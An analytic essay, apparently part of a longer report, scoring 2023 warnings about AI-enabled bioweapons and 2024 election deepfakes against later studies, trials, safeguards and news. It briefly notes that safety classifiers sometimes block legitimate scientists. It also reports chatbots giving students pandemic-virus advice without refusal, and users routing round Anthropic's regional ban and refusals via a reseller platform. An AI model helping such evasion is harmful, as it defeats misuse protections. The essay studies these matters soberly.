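*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course taught by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and gave advice on obtaining them, and one group met no refusals.

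The group concluded from this that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". The unhedged "will" is rare in this literature, but the prediction has no date and depends on someone first identifying a virus that would reliably cause a pandemic. Later in the paper, the group acknowledged that chatbots "cannot yet" reliably walk non-experts through the process, "and certainly not in the course of an hour". They attributed this mainly to limits in public knowledge about such viruses rather than to weaknesses in the chatbots. Nobody in the class did laboratory work, so the exercise could not show whether the students would have succeeded.

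A month later, Bengio (2023) relied on the exercise in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, describing non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving advice on how "to design pandemic-grade pathogens". That goes further than the results, in which the chatbots had pointed the students to viruses already known to science.

His own written warning was that deliberate misuse of AI was "already a possibility with present systems" and that a much broader range of non-experts and malicious actors would now have dangerous capabilities. Amodei, who testified at the same hearing, thought that models could so far supply only some of what an attacker would need, so the safety experts of 2023 did not all agree. In his opening statement, Russell asked, as a precaution, for a rule that regulators should pull from the market any system that helps terrorists build bioweapons, but he made no prediction about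 such weapons.

### The missing comparison with internet search

The classroom exercise had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a chatbot than without one. If 30 of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot and 28 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the chatbot has added two percentage points, not 30.

All three groups at MIT had chatbots and could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much of what they found came from AI. Unlike most novices, they had already heard experts discuss the danger of deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits in their methods section, calling the work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous set of experiments. They published because they thought the results worrying enough to act on. The abstract, the part most people read, includes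 none of these reservations.

That same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called it "an open question" whether the language models of the day taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine. The paper gives several reasons to think they could become better. A chatbot can combine many sources and explain the result in terms a beginner understands. It can also point out things the user did not know to ask about, whereas a search engine mostly answers the query it gets.

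This last point seems the strongest, and it has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. According to one hypothesis cited in the paper, its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working with. He probably would not have looked up the fact, because he didn't know he had it wrong, but a tutor might have corrected him. This example supports the claim that chatbots could help more than search engines, but it does not show that any chatbot did in 2023.

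Amodei partly addressed this by saying that the knowledge in question could not be found on Google but that models supplied some of it. His comparison with search relied on what experts thought Google contained, rather than on a trial with two groups of people. He conceded at the hearing that testers can believe in a test and "find out later that that really wasn't the case". Researchers have since run such trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models greatly improved novices' work on computer-based biology tasks.

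Another reply is that some precautions make sense whatever the comparison shows. Soice and colleagues asked for outside tests of models before release, for companies to remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, and for DNA suppliers to screen every order. The case for screening hardly depends on uplift, because screening would catch a dangerous order whether the customer had learned what to ask for from a chatbot or a textbook. The case for removing publications depends more on uplift, because removal would make models worse at some kinds of biology and would achieve little if a search engine finds the same publications in a minute.

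IBJ also reported the common suspicion that alarm helps companies sell AI. That suspicion applies less to an MIT classroom than to Amodei, though Esvelt had ties to a foundation that works on DNA screening.

### The letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, seven weeks before his three years ended, Amodei signed an open letter asking Congress to make that screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, Esvelt, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

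The signatories distinguished the three claims more clearly than almost anyone had in 2023. They stated as fact that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence on what this meant for present threats "genuinely mixed". They wrote of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode", but they gave no date and did not predict an attack. They also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

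The joint letter's claim is weaker than what Amodei told the Senate. If he believed in June 2026 that models could fill in all the missing pieces, he signed a very mild version of that view. The mild wording is only weak evidence of what he believed, because a joint letter has to be acceptable to its most skeptical signatory, and Kapoor presumably would not have signed anything much stronger.

The headlines were strongly worded. Fortune's headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez was that the chief executives were warning Congress that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", although the article quotes the "real possibility" wording in full. Williams (2026) followed a week later with the headline *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, which could leave a hurried reader thinking such weapons already exist. If no attack follows, somebody will probably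 quote these headlines as another failed prediction by the heads of the AI companies, although they made no such prediction.

### Which warnings can be scored

| Warning | Claim | Date | Strength | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, March 2023 | Capability: AI could help design worse pathogens | None | "Potential applications" | No |
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Uplift: people with little training gain access to pandemic agents | None | "Will", once someone credibly identifies such an agent | Not before that happens |
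| Bengio, July 2023 | Uplift: non-experts can misuse AI | Already in 2023 | "Already a possibility" | Only loosely, against evidence from 2023 |
| Amodei, written, July 2023 | Capability, which could lead to uplift | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Substantial risk", if guardrails are missing | Partly, by testing models without safeguards |
| Amodei, spoken, July 2023 | Capability and uplift | The same | "Substantial risk", later "likely" | Partly, with no stated condition to excuse a miss |
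| FAI letter, June 2026 | Capability: AI outperforms virologists on laboratory questions | Already in 2026 | Stated as fact | Yes |
| The same letter | Uplift: knowledge barriers erode | None | "A real possibility" | No |

None of these warnings gives a date for an attack, so critics misdescribe them when they say that safety experts predicted one by 2025 or 2026 and it never came. A better criticism is that nobody can score some of the warnings as right or wrong.

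Amodei at least made a prediction that could be proved wrong, and the word "all" set a demanding standard. A model that supplied nine of ten missing pieces would not meet it but might still give a dangerous amount of help. Hardly anyone can apply the standard directly, because publishing a list of the missing pieces would help the people he was worried about. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how models do on hard laboratory questions and how much further novices get with a model than without one.

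## What tests of AI help with biology have found

By 2025 the best AI models answered hard questions about laboratory work better than most virologists. In the largest laboratory trial so far, held that summer, novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. Both results matter for judging the bioweapon warnings, which concerned the knowledge models can provide and what people can do with it.

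### Two early comparisons

The MIT classroom exercise of 2023 had no comparison group, but two studies in early 2024 did. RAND had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat, and let half of the 100 participants use GPT-4.

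*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, and that OpenAI found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which could have been due to chance. On OpenAI's ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

These studies are probably the best measurements of how much the models of 2023 helped beyond what a search engine offered, but they have limits. Participants worked only on paper, so the studies did not test whether a plan would work in a laboratory. RAND's teams used public chatbots that sometimes refused to help, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product. OpenAI's four groups had about 25 people each, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

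### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology, ran a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology work. It recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks used a dangerous virus.

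Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a careful design. They registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. (A safety classifier is a separate program that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous exchanges.)

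The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time.

The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. This suggests AI may help, but one significant result is not very surprising given several tasks and two ways of counting participants.

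People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who completed a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance through these steps.

A further analysis, which combined all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matters most for judging the warnings, because it suggests that the AI of mid-2025 was unlikely to have even tripled a novice's chance of success on an average task. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less trust than the measure they had registered in advance.

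#### How much a null result proves

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent in the internet group and 40 percent in the AI group. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

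The trial is fairly strong evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one, as the earlier method of comparing two forecasters shows. Suppose one person believes that AI triples a novice's odds of finishing, and another believes it has no effect. The first should have given a non-significant result a 27 percent chance, and the second about 95 percent. The trial's non-significant result therefore multiplies the odds that the first person is right rather than the second by 0.27/0.95, or about 0.28. If the first person had instead believed that AI doubles the novice's odds, the multiplier would be about 0.67.

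The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face, with some making the work easier and others making it harder. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one project. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

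The other hands-on trials are much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic procedure, some using an AI model and the internet and the others using only the internet. The results favoured the AI group, but a trial of ten people is very weak evidence.

### What forecasters expected of the trial

Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

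| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. These numerical predictions were made in advance and turned out too high. Critics of safety experts should want this kind of evidence, but they rarely cite it.

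Excessive fear of AI may not explain the error. The virologists, who know laboratory work best, were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected AI to add ten percentage points, close to the eight that the superforecasters expected. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between them are noisy.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

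That seems a reasonable response to one trial. An outbreak on that scale might start with an accident in an expert laboratory, without any novices using chatbots. The forecasters' median estimate for the outbreak would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

### Much better results at a computer

AI has helped novices a lot on tasks that can be done entirely at a computer. In a 2026 study, Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed.

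However, the novices often did worse than the AI models did alone. They either failed to get correct answers that the models could give, or got them and then changed them.

The best-known test of AI models on their own is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving laboratory problems. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8 percent and the virologists scored 22.1 percent.

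Experts seem to benefit from AI too. In a 2025 Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task as peers with only the internet. Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later test with 33 biologists, in which those with AI earned 64% of the available points for a plan and those without it earned 37%. None of the plans was fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own models, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate how much they would help with a weapon.

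Some laboratory work no longer requires manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 test in which every AI agent beat the median expert on three kinds of computer-based laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a robot that followed a model's instructions assembled DNA correctly. Assembling DNA is still far from making a pathogen, and few novices have such a robot, but a trial of how well people handle laboratory equipment would not measure what someone could do with a model and a robot.

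### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

The best model beat the virologists with a score of 43.8 percent, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Unlike an expert, who can often spot a wrong answer and ask again, a novice may spend a week following one.

Laboratory work also consists of many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the rest. If a procedure has ten steps and someone has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). A test that scores each answer separately would give this person 80 percent.

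Experts write most test questions, in technical language and with the relevant facts included. The novices in the trial instead had to notice that something had gone wrong, guess which details mattered and describe them to a chatbot. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although that would sometimes have been the easiest way to explain the problem. The heaviest AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

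Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Many commentators attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from a text. If that is the barrier, a better chatbot won't help much. SecureBio's scientists disagree. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals shouldn't count on inexperience to stop people.

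The participants' records partly support them. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had asked for several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people had gone into the laboratory with an approach that could work.

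Excluding the people who chose wrongly raises the success rate in the lab from 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, to 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway, and that the other 29 may have been more capable. SecureBio also has a professional interest in the danger being real. Even so, the models frequently gave bad advice on a step that required no manual skill, and better models could fix that.

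### Why a 2025 trial says little about late 2026

Participants in Active Site's trial used AI models from summer 2025, and two of the newer ones became available only in the last weeks. METR counted four major model launches during the trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, half a year after the last session.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they cope better with badly written questions. That should help novices most, since they tend to write such questions. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that concluded that recent models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from DNA made by a supplier. This doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance, but the models of 2025 often failed to give accurate guidance.

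The forecasters expected slower progress. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect, so these predictions may be too low. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of more advanced models as future work.

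In METR's article, a researcher who helped lead the Active Site trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. The main obstacle is finding people who can run them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, but it took four people more than a year.

### The safeguards of 2025

AI companies acted without waiting for the trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3, against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described this as a precautionary decision. The model had done well enough on its tests that the company could no longer rule out the danger, but it had not confirmed that the danger existed.

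The protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. A later Anthropic risk report also lists monitoring after the fact, limits on access, rewards for people who find vulnerabilities, and security to prevent theft of the model.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

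Until then, companies could cite models' poor scores on biology tests as a sign of safety. Once models outscored the experts, companies lost that evidence, and no laboratory trial had yet replaced it. Both companies acted because they were unsure whether their models were safe.

With hindsight, the models of that summer would probably have given most novices little practical help even without classifiers, so the safeguards may have prevented little at first. They could still have been a good precaution. METR argues that companies need months to build and refine such systems and should have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need. But the safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists' requests.

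By September 2026 Anthropic was less sure that its models were safe without strong limits. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the company can't give the same assurance for today's models. Anthropic has restricted a much wider range of biology questions on recent models, such as Claude Fable 5. Its caution in 2025 is consistent with this assessment, because the earlier safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices recreating known weapons.

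Safeguards matter to the warnings because Amodei's written testimony made the danger conditional on a lack of "appropriate guardrails". Claude and ChatGPT had guardrails for ordinary users well before his three years ended, but other tools had fewer. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 advanced AI tools built specifically for biology. Of the tools classed in the survey as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source, so anyone could download and alter them. These are specialist programs, not chatbots that would tutor a beginner, but they show that guardrails were far from universal.

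### Is there an attack on record?

There appears to be no public record of a biological attack in which AI gave material help. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, September 2026) still described AI-enabled bioweapons as something governments have time to stop. Attempts are harder to rule out, because a government that foiled one might keep it secret.

The nearest thing to a record of attempts comes from Anthropic, which published five cases of possible biological misuse that month. It believed that no company had done so before. All five involved working scientists who got round its ban on users in certain regions, and at least four of the projects had links to a state or a military institute:

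- One person wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make a natural virus more harmful. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The classifier blocked every exchange.
- Another spent weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The classifiers kept this researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.
- A third had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.
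- The last two used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with a medical purpose in view. The classifiers largely let them work, as Anthropic had intended.

Anthropic couldn't tell what the research was for, since the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. It doesn't claim that any of the people involved meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence of imminent threats that Claude is making worse. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

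News coverage was less careful. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote that the company had disrupted "several potential plots", though he also explained that the researchers' purpose was unknown. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the findings, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may be right about some of these researchers, but Anthropic's account doesn't establish it. Jacob Klein, who runs the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

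Even if the worst interpretation of these cases is correct, they differ from what Amodei warned the Senate about because they involve specialists, some of whom already had access to laboratories and dangerous samples.

The first case also shows that one company's safeguards can do little on their own. The scientist had reached Claude through a platform that resold access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it, but the operator returned within days and set up the platform so that biology questions Claude refused went to more permissive models from other companies.

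### The verdict on the bioweapon warnings

Amodei was mostly right about capability. He saw a substantial risk that by July 2026 models would be able to supply all the knowledge an attacker was missing. By early 2025 models beat nearly all virologists on practical questions, and by 2026 they had stopped making several of the errors that had held novices back. The evidence for his claim is much stronger than it was in 2023. A critic could still call it "wrong" because nobody has publicly shown that models can fill in every gap, but that is a demanding test for a claim about a risk. "Premature" fits only the two-year end of his range, since the models of summer 2025 still failed at steps that required only knowledge.

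He was wrong about how much AI would help novices in a laboratory by 2025, and his warning for 2026 is untested. The two-year mark, 25 July 2025, fell in the middle of the Active Site trial. If AI had by then enabled many more people to do this kind of laboratory work, the trial would probably have found more than four successes among 77 people. The trial is therefore good evidence against the early part of his range, but much weaker evidence about July 2026, when the models were a year newer.

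The 2025 trial ran with the safety classifiers off, which came close to meeting the condition in his written testimony, and the novices still did no better. His defenders therefore can't attribute the result to guardrails or say that safeguards averted the danger that summer. The result also weakens the defence that the whole warning is untested because companies added safeguards.

Warnings about uplift may prove to have been premature. Showing this would take a trial with newer models in which novices with AI do much better in the laboratory than novices without it. Until someone runs one, the large gains on computer-based tasks are a reason to expect more uplift, but they don't measure it.

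These warnings gave no dates, so the lack of an attack doesn't make any of them wrong. The companies also can't claim to have prevented an attack, because nobody has shown that anyone they blocked intended one.

The other warnings of 2023, and the letter of June 2026, get more varied verdicts:

- Bengio's claim that the systems of 2023 already gave dangerous capabilities to non-experts was probably wrong, if he meant more than they could get from a search engine. The RAND and OpenAI studies found no clear benefit from the models of that period, although neither study was large enough to exclude a small one.
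- The MIT group's conditional prediction about access to pandemic viruses is still untested.
- Matheny's warning about AI-designed pathogens is untested too. AI has since designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked.
- The signatories of the 2026 letter were right that AI outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. They were also right to call the evidence on present threats mixed.

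## Who predicted that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections

A former head of Google, a machine learning researcher and a journalist made the firmest predictions of trouble in the 2024 elections. AI safety experts were also worried, but they mostly described what could go wrong rather than predicting that it would, often in response to a senator's question.

### What people expected

The warnings covered at least four outcomes, and each needs its own evidence:

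- Many deepfakes would circulate. Researchers can count them, though they will miss those that people send privately.
- Deepfakes would deceive voters. Testing this takes surveys or experiments on whether people believed what they saw.
- Deepfakes would change a result. Somebody would have to show that enough people saw a fake, believed it and voted differently because of it.
- People would stop trusting real evidence. Signs of this include falling trust in news and politicians who get away with calling genuine recordings fake.

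Critics often test only whether a deepfake changed the result, which is the hardest of these effects to detect. Suppose a candidate wins by 10,000 votes out of 5 million. A fake that made 5,001 people, about 0.1 percent of voters, switch to the winner would have decided the election. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, thirty times as large as that share. In a close race, then, a lack of evidence that a deepfake changed the result doesn't show that none did, and a claim that one did is just as hard to prove.

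### "Going to be a mess"

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, made the best-known forecast. On 26 June 2023 he told CNBC, "The 2024 elections are going to be a mess." His reason was that social media companies had not solved the problem of AI-made falsehoods and were shrinking the teams that deal with it, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*.

He went further that day at a festival in Aspen, according to Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). He said the campaign would be "full of false information that anyone can generate", that every side would use AI to hurt its opponents, and that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". On the same panel, Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT also told people not to trust any image, video or audio.

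By October, Schmidt expected AI-made fakes to swamp the elections in India, the United States and Europe. Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) reports that he called the result potentially "an unmitigated disaster", but "potentially" is outside the quotation marks, so it is unclear how much he hedged.

Schmidt predicted a flood of fakes and a loss of trust, and he gave a date. His prediction of a flood can be checked, but "mess" is much harder to judge because somebody will call almost any American election a mess. He did not say in any of these remarks that fakes would change who won.

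Two similar forecasts followed in December 2023. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that AI would make the elections a "hot mess", according to Fortune's *The AI election nightmare is just beginning* (2024). Oreskovic (2023) told readers to "buckle up for AI's crash landing in the 2024 election" in the headline of *An army of 100 million bots and deepfakes*.

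Semafor's *Google's plan to quash AI-generated election misinformation* quoted Schmidt's remark again that December, alongside an Associated Press poll in which nearly six in ten American adults worried that AI would amplify misinformation in the coming election. The Soufan Center, a security research group, also cited Schmidt when it warned that deepfakes "could pose a massive threat" to American democracy. These warnings were therefore partly repetitions of one man's view. The poll measured worry rather than predictions, and some of that worry may have come from the headlines.

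### The World Economic Forum's survey

The most official-looking warning came in January 2024, in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*. The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, had surveyed 1,490 people the previous autumn. Nearly half worked in the private sector and about a fifth in universities. Respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe of 34 global risks over the next two years.

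The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* said that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" in the two years to early 2026. It warned that this could damage the legitimacy of new governments and lead to violence or terrorism. It also predicted a loss of trust, since asking whether something was fake might be enough to discredit it.

The category in the ranking includes false information of every kind, whether or not AI made it. Respondents rated how bad the damage would be, not how likely it was, and gave it an average of 4.7 out of 7. On a separate question, 53 percent put AI-generated misinformation among up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. That doesn't mean they saw a 53 percent chance of a crisis, since a respondent could pick five risks while thinking every risk on the list unlikely.

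The claim became stronger as people repeated it. An article on the World Economic Forum's own website, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), replaced "may" with "will" and said that false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". CNBC Africa reported that concern about AI "disrupting outcomes" had topped the list, which sounds much more like a prediction about who would win.

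The same respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over two years and sixth over ten. This category covers much of what safety experts usually warn about, including cyberattacks and military use. So the people who ranked false information first were mostly not repeating safety experts' other fears about the near future.

### What safety experts said

Sam Altman made his best-known statement on the subject at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, in answer to Senator Josh Hawley. Hawley described a paper in which language models predicted public opinion from the media that people consumed, and asked whether campaigns or foreign powers could use such predictions to steer voters. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade "one of my areas of greatest concern", and said that with an election the next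 year he was "nervous about it".

In that answer, however, Altman was worried about "interactive disinformation", meaning a chatbot that argues with one voter at a time, rather than deepfakes. He also expected people to adapt, as they had to Photoshop, though he thought this would be "like that, but on steroids". Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, added that chatbots might shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. A month earlier, in an article about AI and democracy, Marcus had told Fortune (2023) that "we should be scared shitless", which expressed alarm but didn't predict what would happen.

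The hearing of July 2023, where Amodei gave his bioweapons warning, followed the same pattern. In their opening statements, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell mentioned misinformation only briefly before moving on to other dangers. Senator Richard Blumenthal then asked each of them about "immediate threats to the integrity of our election system". The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded their answers:

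- Amodei listed misinformation, deepfakes and propaganda, called them a timely thing to worry about, and supported a law requiring labels on AI-made content.
- Bengio said that someone could take a freely available model and cheaply tune it to behave like a troll or make better deepfakes. To reduce the chance of AI "massively" influencing voters, he wanted social media accounts limited to people who had proved their identity.
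- Russell was most concerned about personalised disinformation. A foreign power could feed a system everything a person had written online, have it design a campaign for that person, and "do that for a million people before lunch". He said this would have "a far greater effect" than broadcasting the same falsehood to everyone.

None of the witnesses predicted that fakes would change the election result. Senator Amy Klobuchar was at least as worried as they were. She said that people had already made fake videos of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren, and that a small "Produced by AI" mark at the end would not be enough.

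Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He feared that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore", as Fortune (2023) reported, but this warning had no date. He also expected people like Vladimir Putin to use AI to manipulate wars and elections, according to IBTimes UK's *Putin, others can use AI to manipulate wars warns godfather of AI*. That prediction was about what bad actors would try, not whether they would succeed in 2024.

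### Whose predictions were they?

| Who | When | What they expected | How firmly | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | April 2023 | Danger to democracy from AI-made misinformation | Alarm, no forecast | AI critic and campaigner |
| Hinton | May 2023 | People unable to tell what is true | Firm, but undated | Safety expert |
| Altman | May 2023 | Chatbots that manipulate voters | "Nervous" | Head of an AI company |
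| Schmidt | June and October 2023 | Many fakes, loss of trust | Firm, about 2024 | Former head of Google |
| Huttenlocher | June 2023 | Loss of trust | Advice, no forecast | Academic |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Deepfakes and propaganda | A risk | Safety expert and company head |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Cheap trolls, better deepfakes | A risk | Safety expert |
| Russell | July 2023 | Voters deceived by personalised falsehoods | A risk, with a firm claim about its effect | Safety expert |
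| Klobuchar | July 2023 | Voters deceived by fake videos | Already happening | Politician |
| Lambert | December 2023 | A "hot mess" | Firm, about 2024 | AI researcher |
| Oreskovic | December 2023 | Bots and deepfakes | Firm, about 2024 | Journalist |
| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | Disrupted elections, unrest, loss of trust | "May", within two years | International organisation |

Four of these twelve people are clearly safety experts, and a looser count could add Altman and Marcus. The three who said firmly that 2024 would go badly were Schmidt, Lambert and Oreskovic, none of whom is a safety expert in the usual sense. Schmidt is the closest, because at Harvard he also warned that AI could enable massive loss of life. The twelve are not a random sample, because senators and reporters seek out famous AI researchers. A wider count would probably include a larger share of politicians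 and journalists.

It is therefore mostly unfair to cite the 2024 elections as an example of safety experts' failed predictions, though the experts deserve some of the blame for the general alarm. Nobody on the July panel told Blumenthal that the threat might be smaller than he assumed, and Russell's claim about personalised disinformation went beyond the evidence.

### The sceptics of October 2023

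Some researchers said before the elections that these fears were exaggerated. Simon, Altay and Mercier, who study media and how people form beliefs, made the fullest case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They considered three reasons to expect AI to make misinformation worse: there would be more of it, it would be better made, and propagandists could tailor it to each person. They expected "at best modest effects".

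On quantity, they argued that demand, not supply, limits how far misinformation spreads. The internet already holds far more free falsehoods than anyone reads, and most people see very few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most misinformation. These people reject reliable news that they could easily find. AI can produce many more false articles, but people have limited time to read them.

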